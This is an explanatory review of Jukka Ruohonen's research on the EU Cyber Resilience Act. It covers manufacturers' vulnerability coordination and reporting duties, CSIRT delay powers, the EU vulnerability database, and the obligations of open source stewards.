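# Jukka Ruohonen on the EU Cyber Resilience Act and Vulnerability Coordination

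## What does the Cyber Resilience Act ask of manufacturers, and what does Ruohonen say is new?

The Cyber Resilience Act is a European Union regulation that sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It covers almost anything that can connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network, from baby monitors and routers to operating systems and industrial controllers. The legal term for these is "products with digital elements". The EU published the Act in November 2024 as *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Lawmakers wanted to address two problems. The first is that products reach the market with widespread vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) and get security updates only erratically. The second is that buyers know too little to choose the safer products.

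Jukka Ruohonen, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, has examined the Act in a series of papers. The central one is *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which he wrote with Paul Timmers of KU Leuven and the University of Oxford. The first version appeared in December 2024 and the third in November 2025. Ruohonen and Timmers ask which of the Act's requirements for handling vulnerabilities are new. They use conceptual analysis, interpreting the Act's terms and duties and comparing them with related terms in other laws and in the research literature. Readers can check their claims about the law against its text, but their claims about how heavy the duties are need evidence from elsewhere, because they gathered no data from companies.

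### Products, classes and dates

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products, whereas most recent EU security laws regulate organisations. The NIS2 directive of 2022, for example, sets duties for companies and public bodies in important sectors. The Act draws on product safety and consumer protection law. It defines a manufacturer as whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name (Ruohonen usually writes "vendor"). Manufacturers must assess the product's risks, show that it meets the "essential cybersecurity requirements" in Annex I, and affix the CE marking. Part I of the annex covers the product's properties, and Part II covers how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities after the sale. National market surveillance authorities, of the kind that already police food, drugs and chemicals, check compliance.

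How a manufacturer proves conformity depends on the product's category. Most products are in the default category, which Ruohonen calls "normal", and their makers may assess themselves. Annex III lists "important" products in two classes. Class I includes browsers, password managers, operating systems, routers and smart door locks. Their makers can still assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write to add detail to the law. Class II includes firewalls and hypervisors (software that runs several operating systems on one machine), which need an outside assessor. "Critical" products, such as smartcards and smart meter gateways, also need one, and the Commission may make a European security certificate compulsory for them. A product's core function determines its category, so a built-in browser does not make a television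 an important product.

The Act excludes medical devices, motor vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment, which have their own laws, and products made solely for defence or national security. It covers some cloud services. Under Article 3, a product includes its "remote data processing" if the manufacturer designed the remote software, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Recital 12 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles) gives the example of cloud functions that let people control smart home devices from a distance. Cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility are not covered. Ruohonen and Timmers are therefore only partly right when they cite recital 12 to list cloud computing among the exclusions, a point Ruohonen repeats in two later papers.

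The Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 takes the same position. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, software that users access remotely is normally out of scope, but cloud computing is a typical case of remote data processing. A manufacturer's internal systems, such as those for human resources or for distributing updates, do not count. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from another law firm, expects authorities to use it to interpret the Act consistently. The correction is of some importance for vulnerability coordination, because a flaw in the server through which owners operate their security cameras can legally count as a flaw in the camera.

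The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The first, to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). It also covers products already on the market. Most other duties, including everything in Annex I, apply from 11 December 2027.

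### From disclosure to coordination

Someone who finds a flaw in a manufacturer's product can disclose it in several ways. In direct disclosure, the finder contacts the manufacturer and they resolve the matter privately, perhaps without reporting it to any database or authority. In full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, possibly without warning. This practice developed partly as a threat against manufacturers that would not cooperate, but attackers can also read what is published, possibly before a patch exists. In coordinated disclosure, an intermediary helps the finder and manufacturer agree on a fix and a publication date. The intermediary is typically a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), but it can also be a commercial "bug bounty" platform, through which companies pay finders for their reports. Nearly all coordinated disclosure today also gives the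 manufacturer a fixed period to release a patch before anything becomes public.

NIS2 already obliges national CSIRTs to contact the companies concerned, assist finders and negotiate timelines, and the Act builds on those tasks. Ruohonen and Timmers prefer the wider term "vulnerability coordination" because disclosure is a small part of the work, which also includes writing, testing and delivering the patch, assigning the flaw a public identification number, publishing an advisory and filing the details in a database. The term suits Part II of Annex I well because the duties there run from finding flaws to distributing fixes.

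Ruohonen and Timmers call disclosure coordinated only when it involves an intermediary, but the Act uses the term more broadly. Recital 76 describes a "coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy" that also covers reports sent straight to the manufacturer, provided there is a structured process for receiving them. A company that runs its own reporting programme can therefore satisfy the Act without an intermediary.

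### What the GDPR did not already require

In *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR*, Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kang (2025) compared the Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, enforceable since 2018, to identify what the Act adds. They imagined a product that already complies with the GDPR and worked out which of the Act's essential requirements its maker would still have to meet. The comparison covers only products that process personal data.

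The two laws overlap considerably, though not exactly. Both call for protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, collecting no more of it than a purpose needs, logging what happens to it, allowing its erasure, and testing security regularly. Under the Act, however, data minimisation also covers non-personal data, and the integrity duty also covers commands, programs and configuration. The three authors classify under availability a duty that they describe as new, though it could fairly have been counted separately. It requires a product to disturb the services of other devices and networks as little as possible. They connect this duty with Mirai, a network of hijacked household and other connected devices.

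Their own count of new requirements is seven:

- no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the product goes on the market
- secure default settings
- security updates, typically for at least five years
- a small attack surface, meaning few points at which an attacker can get in
- techniques that limit the damage when someone does exploit a flaw
- a software bill of materials, a formal record of the software's components
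- vulnerability coordination, including a disclosure policy

"New" here means absent from the GDPR, not unfamiliar to engineers. The operating system OpenBSD, for example, has long shipped with secure defaults.

The first requirement is that a product "be made available on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Ruohonen and colleagues ask who has to know about a vulnerability for it to count, and provisionally answer that manufacturers can concentrate on the major international vulnerability databases. Recital 66 partly supports this, since it presents the EU's own vulnerability database as an aid for detecting such flaws. But the Act also obliges manufacturers to document vulnerabilities they become aware of, including through information from third parties. If a manufacturer's own testers find a serious flaw a week before launch, or an outsider reports one by email, it would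 be odd to call the flaw unknown just because no database lists it. So the databases seem to be the minimum a manufacturer has to check, and it can probably be held to know about other flaws too.

"Exploitable" is more open to interpretation. Article 3 defines it as having the potential to be used effectively by an adversary "under practical operational conditions". A manufacturer might reasonably argue that a flaw in a library function is not exploitable if its product never calls that function. The manufacturer would still need to know that its product contains the library, which is why Ruohonen and colleagues tie this requirement to the bill of materials.

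Security updates are probably the most expensive of the seven for makers of cheap devices. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay and, as a rule, free of charge throughout a support period. The mapping paper gives this period as generally five years and finds the wording vague. The text in the Official Journal is clearer, requiring the support period to reflect how long people can expect to use the product, with a minimum of five years unless the expected use is shorter. A machine that factories keep for fifteen years therefore needs much more than five years of support. Each update must also remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later.

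Where technically feasible, manufacturers must provide security updates separately from feature updates, so that users can get security fixes without accepting new features. The paper calls automatic updating optional. This is true for users, who may switch it off or postpone updates, but manufacturers must enable it by default where it is applicable. Ruohonen and colleagues raise two sensible worries about updates. Faulty updates are common in some industries and could do great harm in industrial control systems. An update mechanism also gives attackers another way in, which is in tension with the duty to keep the attack surface small.

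The last of the seven requirements is that manufacturers "put in place and enforce" a coordinated disclosure policy. They must give a contact address for reports and tell users where to find the policy. The process should let manufacturers diagnose and repair a flaw before the details go public. Finders who report through a CSIRT can ask to stay anonymous. Manufacturers may pay for reports but don't have to.

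From December 2027, Part II of the annex will also require manufacturers to publicly describe the flaw a security update fixes, its severity and its impact, once the update is available. They may delay in justified cases until users have had the chance to install the patch. Ruohonen and Timmers do not mention this duty, and write that "silent patching", where a manufacturer finds and fixes a flaw without telling anyone, falls outside the Act. Silent patching does not trigger the mandatory reports to authorities, which concern only flaws that attackers have already used, but a manufacturer that does it habitually will be breaking the law by failing to disclose the flaws publicly.

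In a companion study, *An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK®'s Mitigations*, Ruohonen, Kang and Ramadan (2025) compared the Act with engineering practice by manually matching its essential requirements with the defences in ATT&CK. The non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK as a catalogue of real attack techniques and countermeasures. Of its 44 defences for enterprises, 41 matched a requirement. The exceptions were threat intelligence, staff training and a separate communication channel for emergencies, which concern organisations more than products. The Act's requirements for data minimisation, data erasure and vulnerability coordination had no counterpart in ATT&CK. Ruohonen and his colleagues see the good fit as supporting the Act's legitimacy, since its requirements are well-known ways to improve security.

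### Are the new duties modest?

Ruohonen and Timmers conclude that the Act's new obligations for vulnerability coordination "cannot be argued to be substantial", because responsible manufacturers have long done many of the things it requires. The GDPR mapping similarly concludes that the requirements do not seem "overly burdensome", though they may be hard to meet for specialised products. Neither paper measures anything to support this. The argument about responsible manufacturers is also circular, since a responsible firm is more or less defined as one that already has a disclosure policy and patches promptly. It would help to know how many firms did these things before the law pushed them to.

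In *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025) examined the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main stock index, in spring 2023 and again in January 2025. They searched company websites and Google for public disclosure programmes, and looked for a security.txt file, a standard text file that lists contacts for reporting vulnerabilities.

| Of the original 40 companies | 2023 | 2025 |
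|---|---|---|
| Any channel for reporting flaws | 20 (50%) | 37 (92.5%) |
| Disclosure programme | 19 | 29 |
| security.txt file | 10 | 35 |

The 2023 column is some evidence against Ruohonen's judgement, because half of these companies, which are among the richest in Europe, offered no visible way to report a flaw. The 2025 column supports it better, since most had caught up almost three years before the duty applies. Even then, 11 of the 40 had no public disclosure programme. Eight of those 11 had only a security.txt file, which supplies the contact address that the Act requires but is not itself a policy.

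Neef and colleagues also sent out questionnaires, but only eight companies answered, so the responses give limited evidence of whether the law caused the change. Two companies named legal compliance as a motive, and one of these called it the primary goal, mentioning both NIS2 and the Act. The researchers cannot rule out that their own enquiries prompted some companies to act. Programme budgets varied widely, from between €10,000 and €100,000 at one company to more than €1 million at another. Several companies complained of too few staff, while one found the hurdles not that big.

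The sample is a limited test because the DAX includes banks and insurers, whose main business is not making connected products, and contains no small firms. The duties would weigh most on a small manufacturer with no security staff, such as a maker of smart plugs. On this evidence, "modest" seems a fair description for large companies that already had a security team, but for other companies it is a guess, and probably an optimistic one.

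Ruohonen is more concerned about the public administration of these rules. In *The Incoherency Risk in the EU's New Cyber Security Policies*, Ruohonen (2024) examined the Act, then still a proposal, alongside NIS2, the Critical Entities Resilience directive on essential services and the proposed Cyber Solidarity Act on cross-border crises. He argued that the four had substantially increased the complexity of EU security administration, with new bodies overlapping old ones, and that products outside the stricter classes may get little scrutiny. He also worried about trust. Some member states feared that reports of exploited flaws sent to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would spread too widely, and he noted that nothing clearly prevented the reports from reaching EU bodies with an interest in using such flaws. He presented these as risks, not findings, and still expected the four laws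 to improve security significantly.

Ruohonen and Timmers call it a notable limitation that the Act does not protect people who find vulnerabilities from criminal or civil liability for disclosing them. Recital 75 of the text in the Official Journal acknowledges that researchers risk liability in some member states, but it only encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting them and to exempt them from civil claims. Encouragement in a recital gives researchers no right they could rely on in court. A manufacturer can promise in its disclosure policy not to sue, but that promise does not bind public prosecutors. From December 2027, every manufacturer in scope will have to provide an address for vulnerability reports, but the legal risk of using it will still depend on the country.

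## When must an exploited vulnerability be reported, and who gets to know?

Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in their products. Article 3(42) of the Act defines this as a flaw "for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. For example, a manufacturer must report a hole in a router's login page once it learns that attackers are using the hole to take over home networks. It does not have to report the same hole when a researcher finds it in a laboratory, because recital 68 exempts good-faith testing. Article 14 makes no exception for products whose support has ended, so a company may have to report attacks on a router it stopped patching years ago.

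Manufacturers must also report "severe incidents", which typically start in their own systems. Recital 68 gives the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates. Under Article 14(5), an incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code in the product or in a user's systems. Ruohonen and Timmers find it unclear what separates a severe incident from an ordinary one, and their complaint is partly justified because "could" covers a great deal.

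### Whose evidence?

Ruohonen and Timmers worry most about the words "reliable evidence". They ask whose evidence counts, and warn that manufacturers may underreport if they alone decide. Recital 68 partly supports this worry. It describes cases in which "a manufacturer establishes" that a breach resulted from a flaw in its product, and a manufacturer could avoid establishing this by not investigating thoroughly.

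They also name two things that limit the problem. Public authorities and other companies collect their own intelligence on attacks, so it may later emerge that a manufacturer broke the law by keeping quiet. Market surveillance authorities can also carry out "sweeps", coordinated checks on a type of product in which inspectors may buy products under a cover identity. Sweeps look like the weaker check, because testing a router can reveal a flaw but not whether the maker knew somebody was exploiting it, unless inspectors also go through the company's records.

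Article 71 brought forward the reporting duty, but the articles on sweeps and penalties apply only from 11 December 2027. For its first fifteen months, the duty is therefore not backed by the Act's own fines, which can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Even after that, micro and small enterprises will not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Ruohonen and Timmers discuss neither the delay nor the exemption, both of which make underreporting more likely than their analysis suggests.

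Two other provisions discourage underreporting. If an outsider tells a CSIRT about an exploited flaw, Article 15(4) requires the CSIRT to inform the manufacturer, which can then hardly claim it didn't know. Under Article 17(4), the mere act of reporting does not increase a company's liability, so the company has one less legal reason not to report.

The Commission's guidance of July 2026 partly settles whose evidence counts. According to SAFECode, an industry group for software security, the guidance mentions several sources of awareness: customer reports, threat intelligence, security researchers, government notifications, telemetry and internal monitoring. So the evidence need not be the manufacturer's own. A manufacturer counts as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*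 (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act. The manufacturer still makes that assessment, though, and the reporting platform does not yet record when it became aware of an exploited flaw. An authority checking whether a company met the 24-hour deadline will have to rely largely on the company's own records.

The reporting duty does not cover silent patching of flaws that attackers have not used, and the separate duty to publish fixed flaws will restrict the practice mainly for newer products. Under Article 69, a product placed on the market before the Annex I requirements apply has to meet them only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. Makers of older products can therefore go on patching silently, as long as they report any flaw that attackers have used.

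### Comparison with the US catalogue

Ruohonen and Timmers compare the EU definition with the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. By their account, a flaw must meet three conditions to enter the catalogue:

- It has a CVE identifier, the public number by which most of the industry refers to a flaw.
- There is reliable evidence that someone has used it to run malicious code, or tried to. An attempt against a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to attract attackers, is enough.
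- Clear guidance exists on what users can do about it, such as installing a patch or applying a workaround.

An exploited vulnerability must be reported under the Act even if it has no CVE identifier or patch. Article 14 is meant to bring such new flaws to light. The definition also does not mention malicious code, so a flaw that attackers use only to knock routers offline would have to be reported in the EU, whereas denial-of-service attacks do not qualify a flaw for the US catalogue. The US test is probably broader for failed attacks, because the EU definition requires that someone "has exploited" the flaw and recital 68 refers to a security breach.

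The two authors wonder whether authorities will use the US catalogue to help enforce the Act. A listing could serve as evidence against a manufacturer, which would struggle to explain why it had not reported the flaw. But a flaw's absence from the catalogue would prove little, because CISA lists a flaw only once it has a CVE identifier and a remedy, and manufacturers must report to the EU without waiting for either.

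### A worked example

Suppose a Finnish company makes a router and sells it in Finland, Germany and Spain. At 09:00 on Monday 5 October 2026 it becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the router. It releases a patch ten days later.

| Date | Event | What the company must report |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 5 October, 09:00 | Company becomes aware | |
| Tue 6 October, 09:00 | Early warning due | That the flaw is under attack, and the countries where the company knows the router is available |
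| Thu 8 October, 09:00 | Vulnerability notification due | General information on the product, flaw and exploit, measures that the company and users can take, and how sensitive the information is |
| Thu 15 October | Patch available | |
| Thu 29 October | Final report due | The flaw's severity and impact, details of the patch, and any information on the attackers |

For an exploited vulnerability, the law requires a final report within 14 days of when "a corrective or mitigating measure is available". Ruohonen and Timmers write "within two weeks" next to the deadlines of 24 and 72 hours, which suggests that all three run from the same moment. The company would then have to file by Monday 19 October, four days after the patch. Under the law, if the patch took three months, the final report could wait until two weeks after that, although the CSIRT can ask for an intermediate report in the meantime.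 If the company told users on 7 October to switch off remote administration, and this was enough to stop the attacks, the 14 days would arguably run from then, because the advice would count as a mitigating measure. For severe incidents, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

The company files each report once, through ENISA's online Single Reporting Platform. It addresses the report to the CSIRT of the country where it mainly takes decisions about its products' security, here Finland. ENISA can see the report at the same moment, so it normally does not have to wait for the CSIRT to pass it on. This differs from the account by Ruohonen and Timmers, who call coordination between the national and EU levels vertical and describe the CSIRT as passing the information upwards.

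The Finnish CSIRT then forwards the report without delay to its counterparts in Germany and Spain, which is horizontal coordination. Each of the three CSIRTs also gives its own country's market surveillance authorities the information they need, and Ruohonen and Timmers count this as horizontal too. They expect it to complicate matters substantially, because a country may have many such authorities, from product safety agencies to customs. A country could avoid some of these complications by making its CSIRT a market surveillance authority as well. Ruohonen and Timmers also point out that software sold online has no obvious territory, so a report about it will presumably go to every CSIRT in the EU.

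Router owners should also hear about the attacks. Article 14(8) requires manufacturers to inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw and any steps they can take to protect themselves. It sets no deadline in hours. If the manufacturer is slow, a CSIRT may inform users itself when this is proportionate and necessary to limit the harm.

### The power to delay

In October 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, several dozen security experts published an open letter objecting to the requirement that manufacturers tell government agencies about exploited flaws within 24 hours, when there would often be no patch. They argued that a government-held collection of unpatched flaws would attract hackers, and that intelligence services might use the flaws for spying. They also feared that early reports would disrupt cooperation between manufacturers and researchers.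 They wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence or surveillance, and a reporting deadline that started only once a fix was available.

Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but let CSIRTs delay passing reports on. Ruohonen and Timmers explain that this power settled the dispute with companies and member states over how widely reports would spread. It answers only part of the experts' letter, because they did not want governments to hold information on unpatched flaws at all, and the first CSIRT still gets its warning within a day. Articles 14 to 17 also contain no ban on intelligence use. However, the 72-hour notification needs to give only the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, which is far less than working attack code. ENISA must also ensure that information about flaws without a remedy is shared only with those who need to know. The Act thus reduces the danger the experts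 described, but a skilled attacker could still learn a lot from knowing which part of which router to examine.

Ruohonen and Timmers think the conditions for delay are "so loose that most cases could be delayed in principle". They list three: attackers have exploited the flaw in only one member state, reporting would harm a state's essential interests, or reporting would create an imminent high risk. But their summary merges two powers in Article 16(2).

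The Act lets the CSIRT that receives a report delay sharing it with other CSIRTs in "exceptional circumstances", on justified cybersecurity grounds and for no longer than strictly necessary. The manufacturer can ask for a delay, but the CSIRT decides, and it must immediately tell ENISA why it is delaying and when it will share the report. The three listed conditions do not apply to this power.

The three conditions belong to the other exception, which limits what ENISA sees and applies only in "particularly exceptional circumstances". If the manufacturer states in its 72-hour notification that one of them holds, ENISA at first learns only that a notification was made, the general nature of the product and the exploit, and that the manufacturer has raised security grounds. ENISA cannot order the CSIRT to release the rest, but it can recommend release if it sees a systemic risk to the EU market.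 The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting obligations also presents the two exceptions separately.

Since then the Commission has tightened the rules on delayed sharing between CSIRTs. It adopted the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) in December 2025, a month after the latest version of Ruohonen and Timmers's paper. A CSIRT that wants to delay because of what a report contains must now find that the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits, and that restrictions on how recipients handle the report would not be enough. At least one of four further conditions must also hold:

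- The manufacturer expects to provide an effective fix or workaround within 72 hours. If it fails to do so, the CSIRT must share the report.
- The report contains enough information for someone to build an attack from it.
- The CSIRT can share part of the report, and that part is enough for other countries to protect themselves.
- The CSIRT is already acting as intermediary in a coordinated disclosure of the same flaw.

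A CSIRT may also withhold a report from a particular counterpart that has suffered a security incident or seems unable to keep the information confidential. If ENISA's platform has been compromised, the CSIRT can withhold reports from the platform altogether.

In the router example, the Finnish CSIRT could not use the 72-hour condition on 5 October, because the patch was ten days away. It might argue that the report would enable an attack, and the delay could then last until the patch came out. The new rules therefore still leave room for judgement, which a cautious CSIRT could use generously, but "most cases" no longer seems a fair description of what it may hold back. The criticism that the rules are too loose applies better to the limits on ENISA's access, because that restriction appears to start with the manufacturer's own statement and nobody has further defined an "imminent high cybersecurity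 risk". But the restriction covers only the 72-hour notification, so ENISA will already have seen the early warning.

By 11 September 2028 the Commission must report on how well the platform works and whether delays by CSIRTs have kept information from reaching other countries in time. Until then, outsiders will probably find it hard to judge how often CSIRTs use their power to delay.

### The platform since September

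ENISA opened the Single Reporting Platform on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting duty began. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, describes how it worked at launch. Companies sign in through the EU's common login service and name one main representative and up to 20 others. The CSIRT then confirms the representatives' link to the company. While waiting for confirmation, representatives can file up to 20 notifications.

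If a company picks the wrong CSIRT, its notification may be invalid and it may have to file again. This is a particular risk for firms with no main establishment in the EU, which have to work out the right country from the location of their authorised representative, importer, distributor or users. Companies could not connect their own systems to the platform, so staff had to type each notification into a web form, which was available only in English.

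The platform also doesn't accept voluntary reports yet. Before the launch, ENISA suggested on its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page that anyone could submit them from September, but according to Markovic they will come in a later phase. Outsiders who see an attack are one of the few independent checks on underreporting by manufacturers. They can still contact a CSIRT directly, but they have no common EU channel. Markovic describes what the platform could do in its first days, but gives no figures on how many reports companies filed or how quickly CSIRTs shared them.

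Companies need to "report only once" under the Cyber Resilience Act, as ENISA's factsheet *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) promises, but other EU laws may require separate reports. If the attack on the router maker also exposed customers' personal data, the company might have to notify a data protection authority, and NIS2 has its own reporting duties. The Act only encourages member states to set up national entry points for several kinds of report. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single EU entry point for incident reports under several laws, as part of its Digital Omnibus package of amendments. The platform that opened in September 2026 does not serve as this single entry point.

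### What the European database shows

ENISA adds the reported flaw to the European Union Vulnerability Database (EUVD) once a fix is available and the manufacturer agrees. NIS2 required ENISA to set up this public database. In *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database*, Ruohonen (2026) presents what he believes is the first empirical study of it. He collected entries for 1,510 actively exploited vulnerabilities and 1,291 vulnerabilities that ENISA or the European CSIRTs had coordinated. He gives the collection date as 15 December 2026, which must be a mistake because he was writing in mid-February 2026. He probably meant December 2025. The data predate mandatory reporting, and the exploited entries, which go back to about 2015, come from other databases that the EUVD copies, so the data don't yet show what manufacturers report under the Act.

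The exploited flaws were severe, with median scores well above 8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry's usual measure of severity. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, and the exploited flaws' scores on it were also high, with a mean of 56% and a median of 73%. The European-coordinated flaws scored lower on both measures. Ruohonen takes this as tentative support for the prediction system. The support is weak because he scored flaws that attackers had already used, and testing a prediction requires scores from before the attacks.

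No flaw appeared in both groups. Ruohonen infers that the CSIRTs and ENISA have not been active in checking whether the flaws they handle are under attack. That may be right, but the lack of overlap could also mean that coordinated disclosure is working, since it is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers find them. Large vendors such as Microsoft, or the US non-profit MITRE, also assigned the identifiers for many of the exploited flaws, so European authorities had little part in those cases.

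Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, had assigned more of the coordinated entries than all other European public authorities combined. Poland came second, Finland and Slovakia had a few each, and the remaining countries had none. These figures are only a rough guide, because they count assigned identifiers and leave out any CSIRT that helped coordinate but let the vendor do the numbering. The new duty in Article 14 sends each report to a CSIRT according to where the manufacturer is based, regardless of that CSIRT's experience, so some urgent reports will go first to teams with almost no visible record of this work.

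Ruohonen puts ENISA's own share at about 2.1% of "all vulnerabilities archived to the EUVD", but he had collected only the exploited and coordinated entries, not the whole database. He most likely means 2.1% of the 1,291 coordinated entries, or about 27 flaws, because the sentence comes in a passage about European coordination. If he means 2.1% of both groups together, the number would be about 59. He thinks the new platform may give ENISA a larger role. Coordinated entries had already grown from almost none in late 2024 to nearly as many as the exploited ones little more than a year later.

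## What does the Act change for open source software?

Many connected products contain open source components that their makers downloaded free of charge from a volunteer or a foundation, so the maker of a router under attack may not have written the faulty code. The Act defines free and open source software as software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. According to Orrick, the Commission takes "openly shared" to mean available to the public, so a company that shows its code only to paying customers gets none of the Act's relief for open source.

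Open source organisations opposed the Act while lawmakers were negotiating it. In 2023 the Linux Foundation published a post titled *Open Source and the CRA: It Will Not Work*. Ruohonen and Timmers cite it for the argument that the Act might block the online distribution of open source software in the EU, and suggest that this may have been just aggressive lobbying. They side with Bert Hubert, a Dutch software developer who wrote that year of "regulatory anger" and concluded that the new duties were modest and fairly easy to meet.

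Both sides may have had a point, because the text changed after the Commission's 2022 proposal. The proposal already excluded non-commercial open source, but only in a recital, which treated any charge for technical support as a sign of commercial activity. It had no separate category for foundations, so a foundation whose software counted as commercial would have had the duties of a manufacturer. The final text disregards how a project finances its development, creates a lighter regime for foundations and exempts them from fines. Ruohonen and Timmers concede that the lobbying may have worked, in which case the Linux Foundation's warning is better evidence about the draft than about the final law.

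### When open source counts as commercial

The Act applies to a product only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Recital 17 sets the aim of allowing for the different ways people develop open source software. Under recital 18, such software counts as commercial only if its publisher monetises it, regardless of who paid for its development. Software from a non-profit organisation that spends all its earnings after costs on non-profit goals is also not commercial.

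Ruohonen and Timmers complain that Article 3, which contains the Act's definitions, does not define monetisation, ultimate intentions, regular contributions or financial assistance. They are right about Article 3, but they treat two separate tests as one. They quote recital 19's phrase "ultimately intended for commercial activities" as the limit of the Act's scope for open source. The phrase helps determine which unmonetised software can have a "steward", the Act's term for an organisation that gives such software sustained support. Whether someone is a manufacturer depends instead on recitals 15 and 18. Ruohonen and Timmers do not discuss recital 15, which lists signs of commerce such as charging a price, charging more than cost for technical support, and accepting donations that exceed costs.

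Under the Act, companies that sell open source software have all the duties of a manufacturer, while foundations have only a few. The mix-up leads to the mistaken conclusion that foundations are the Act's main target in open source.

The Commission's July 2026 guidance settles most everyday cases. According to Orrick, a person or company is the software's manufacturer if they charge for the software itself, give it away but use it to make money from other services, or require users' personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. Offering optional paid support or training alongside a free download does not count as commerce. A donation link does not count either, even if donations exceed costs, unless users effectively have to donate to get access.

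The guidance is more lenient about donations than recital 15, although the recital also excuses donations accepted without the intention of making a profit. A publisher who relies on the more lenient reading takes a small risk, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively, as the Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out.

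Stefane Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, an article on the French site LinuxFr.org, identifies a more awkward problem for the many software companies that sell one edition of a program and give away a nearly identical "community" edition. Under the guidance, such a company is the manufacturer of the paid edition and the steward of the free one. But the English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which Fermigier reads as excluding all manufacturers. The French text has "other than *the* manufacturer", which excludes them only for the same product. He concludes that the guidance grants something that no version of the law states.

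That seems slightly too strict. If the two editions count as different products, the French wording allows the arrangement, and the English can be read the same way. But Fermigier is right that these companies depend on a document the Commission can revise.

### A volunteer, a foundation and a company

Suppose that volunteers write an open source library for decoding video, a foundation supports it, and a company builds it into a security camera.

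A volunteer who only contributes code to a library has no duties under the Act, because whoever publishes the library and controls its releases is responsible for it. If the publisher is an individual who gives the library away, he or she has no duties either.

The foundation is a steward if it publishes the library and gives it sustained support, and if the library is meant for commercial use. Under recital 19, regular contributions of code or money from the camera company would be enough to show that the library is meant for such use. *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?*, from OSADL, a German cooperative that advises industrial companies on open source, names the Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V. as very probable stewards. A company can also be a steward if it publishes and maintains a library without monetising it. But not every project needs a steward, according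 to the playbook for stewards from OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security organisation. For many libraries, only the companies that use them will therefore have duties under the Act.

The camera company is a manufacturer, and its duties cover the whole camera, including its copy of the library. It must exercise due diligence when it chooses components, and it may not ship the camera with a known exploitable flaw, even if somebody else wrote the faulty code. Fermigier reads the Act as requiring the company to report an exploited flaw in the library only if the camera contains the vulnerable code and can run it. Selling the camera does not turn the library into a commercial product, because Recital 18, which OSADL quotes in its advice, treats a component as on the market only if its original manufacturer monetises it.

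### What stewards have to do

The European Commission calls the rules for stewards "light-touch". Article 24 contains three duties:

- Stewards must adopt a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, effective handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting.
- They must cooperate with market surveillance authorities, which can ask for the policy.
- They must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents.

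Ruohonen and Timmers consider the first two mostly documentation and expect that most large foundations already have such policies. The law firm BCLP, in *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, questions how much a policy can achieve, since the developers a steward supports do not have to patch anything.

The two authors leave out an important limit on the third duty. Under Article 24(3), a steward must report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that it is involved in developing the product, and severe incidents only to the extent that they affect systems it provides for the development work. A foundation that only manages a project's trademark and organises its conferences therefore has nothing to report. One that hosts the source code must report a serious break-in on its servers, and one that employs programmers to work on the library must also report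 exploited flaws in it.

The start date for stewards is not entirely clear. *Art. 24 CRA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's online copy of the article, marks it as applying from 11 December 2027. Article 14 has applied since September 2026, but it addresses manufacturers, so stewards probably don't have to comply with it until 2027 either.

Ruohonen and Timmers think foundations may find the reporting duty difficult, because they develop software but seldom deploy it. A foundation cannot see attackers exploiting its library inside somebody else's cameras. But the duty begins only when the steward becomes aware of an attack, and Article 24 does not require it to look for one, so a foundation without evidence is not breaking the law. The more likely problem is that stewards will file few reports and authorities will learn little from them. BCLP is more hopeful, because open source communities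 usually know about flaws and act quickly. But they can know about a flaw without knowing that someone is exploiting it, and they will depend on users and security companies to tell them.

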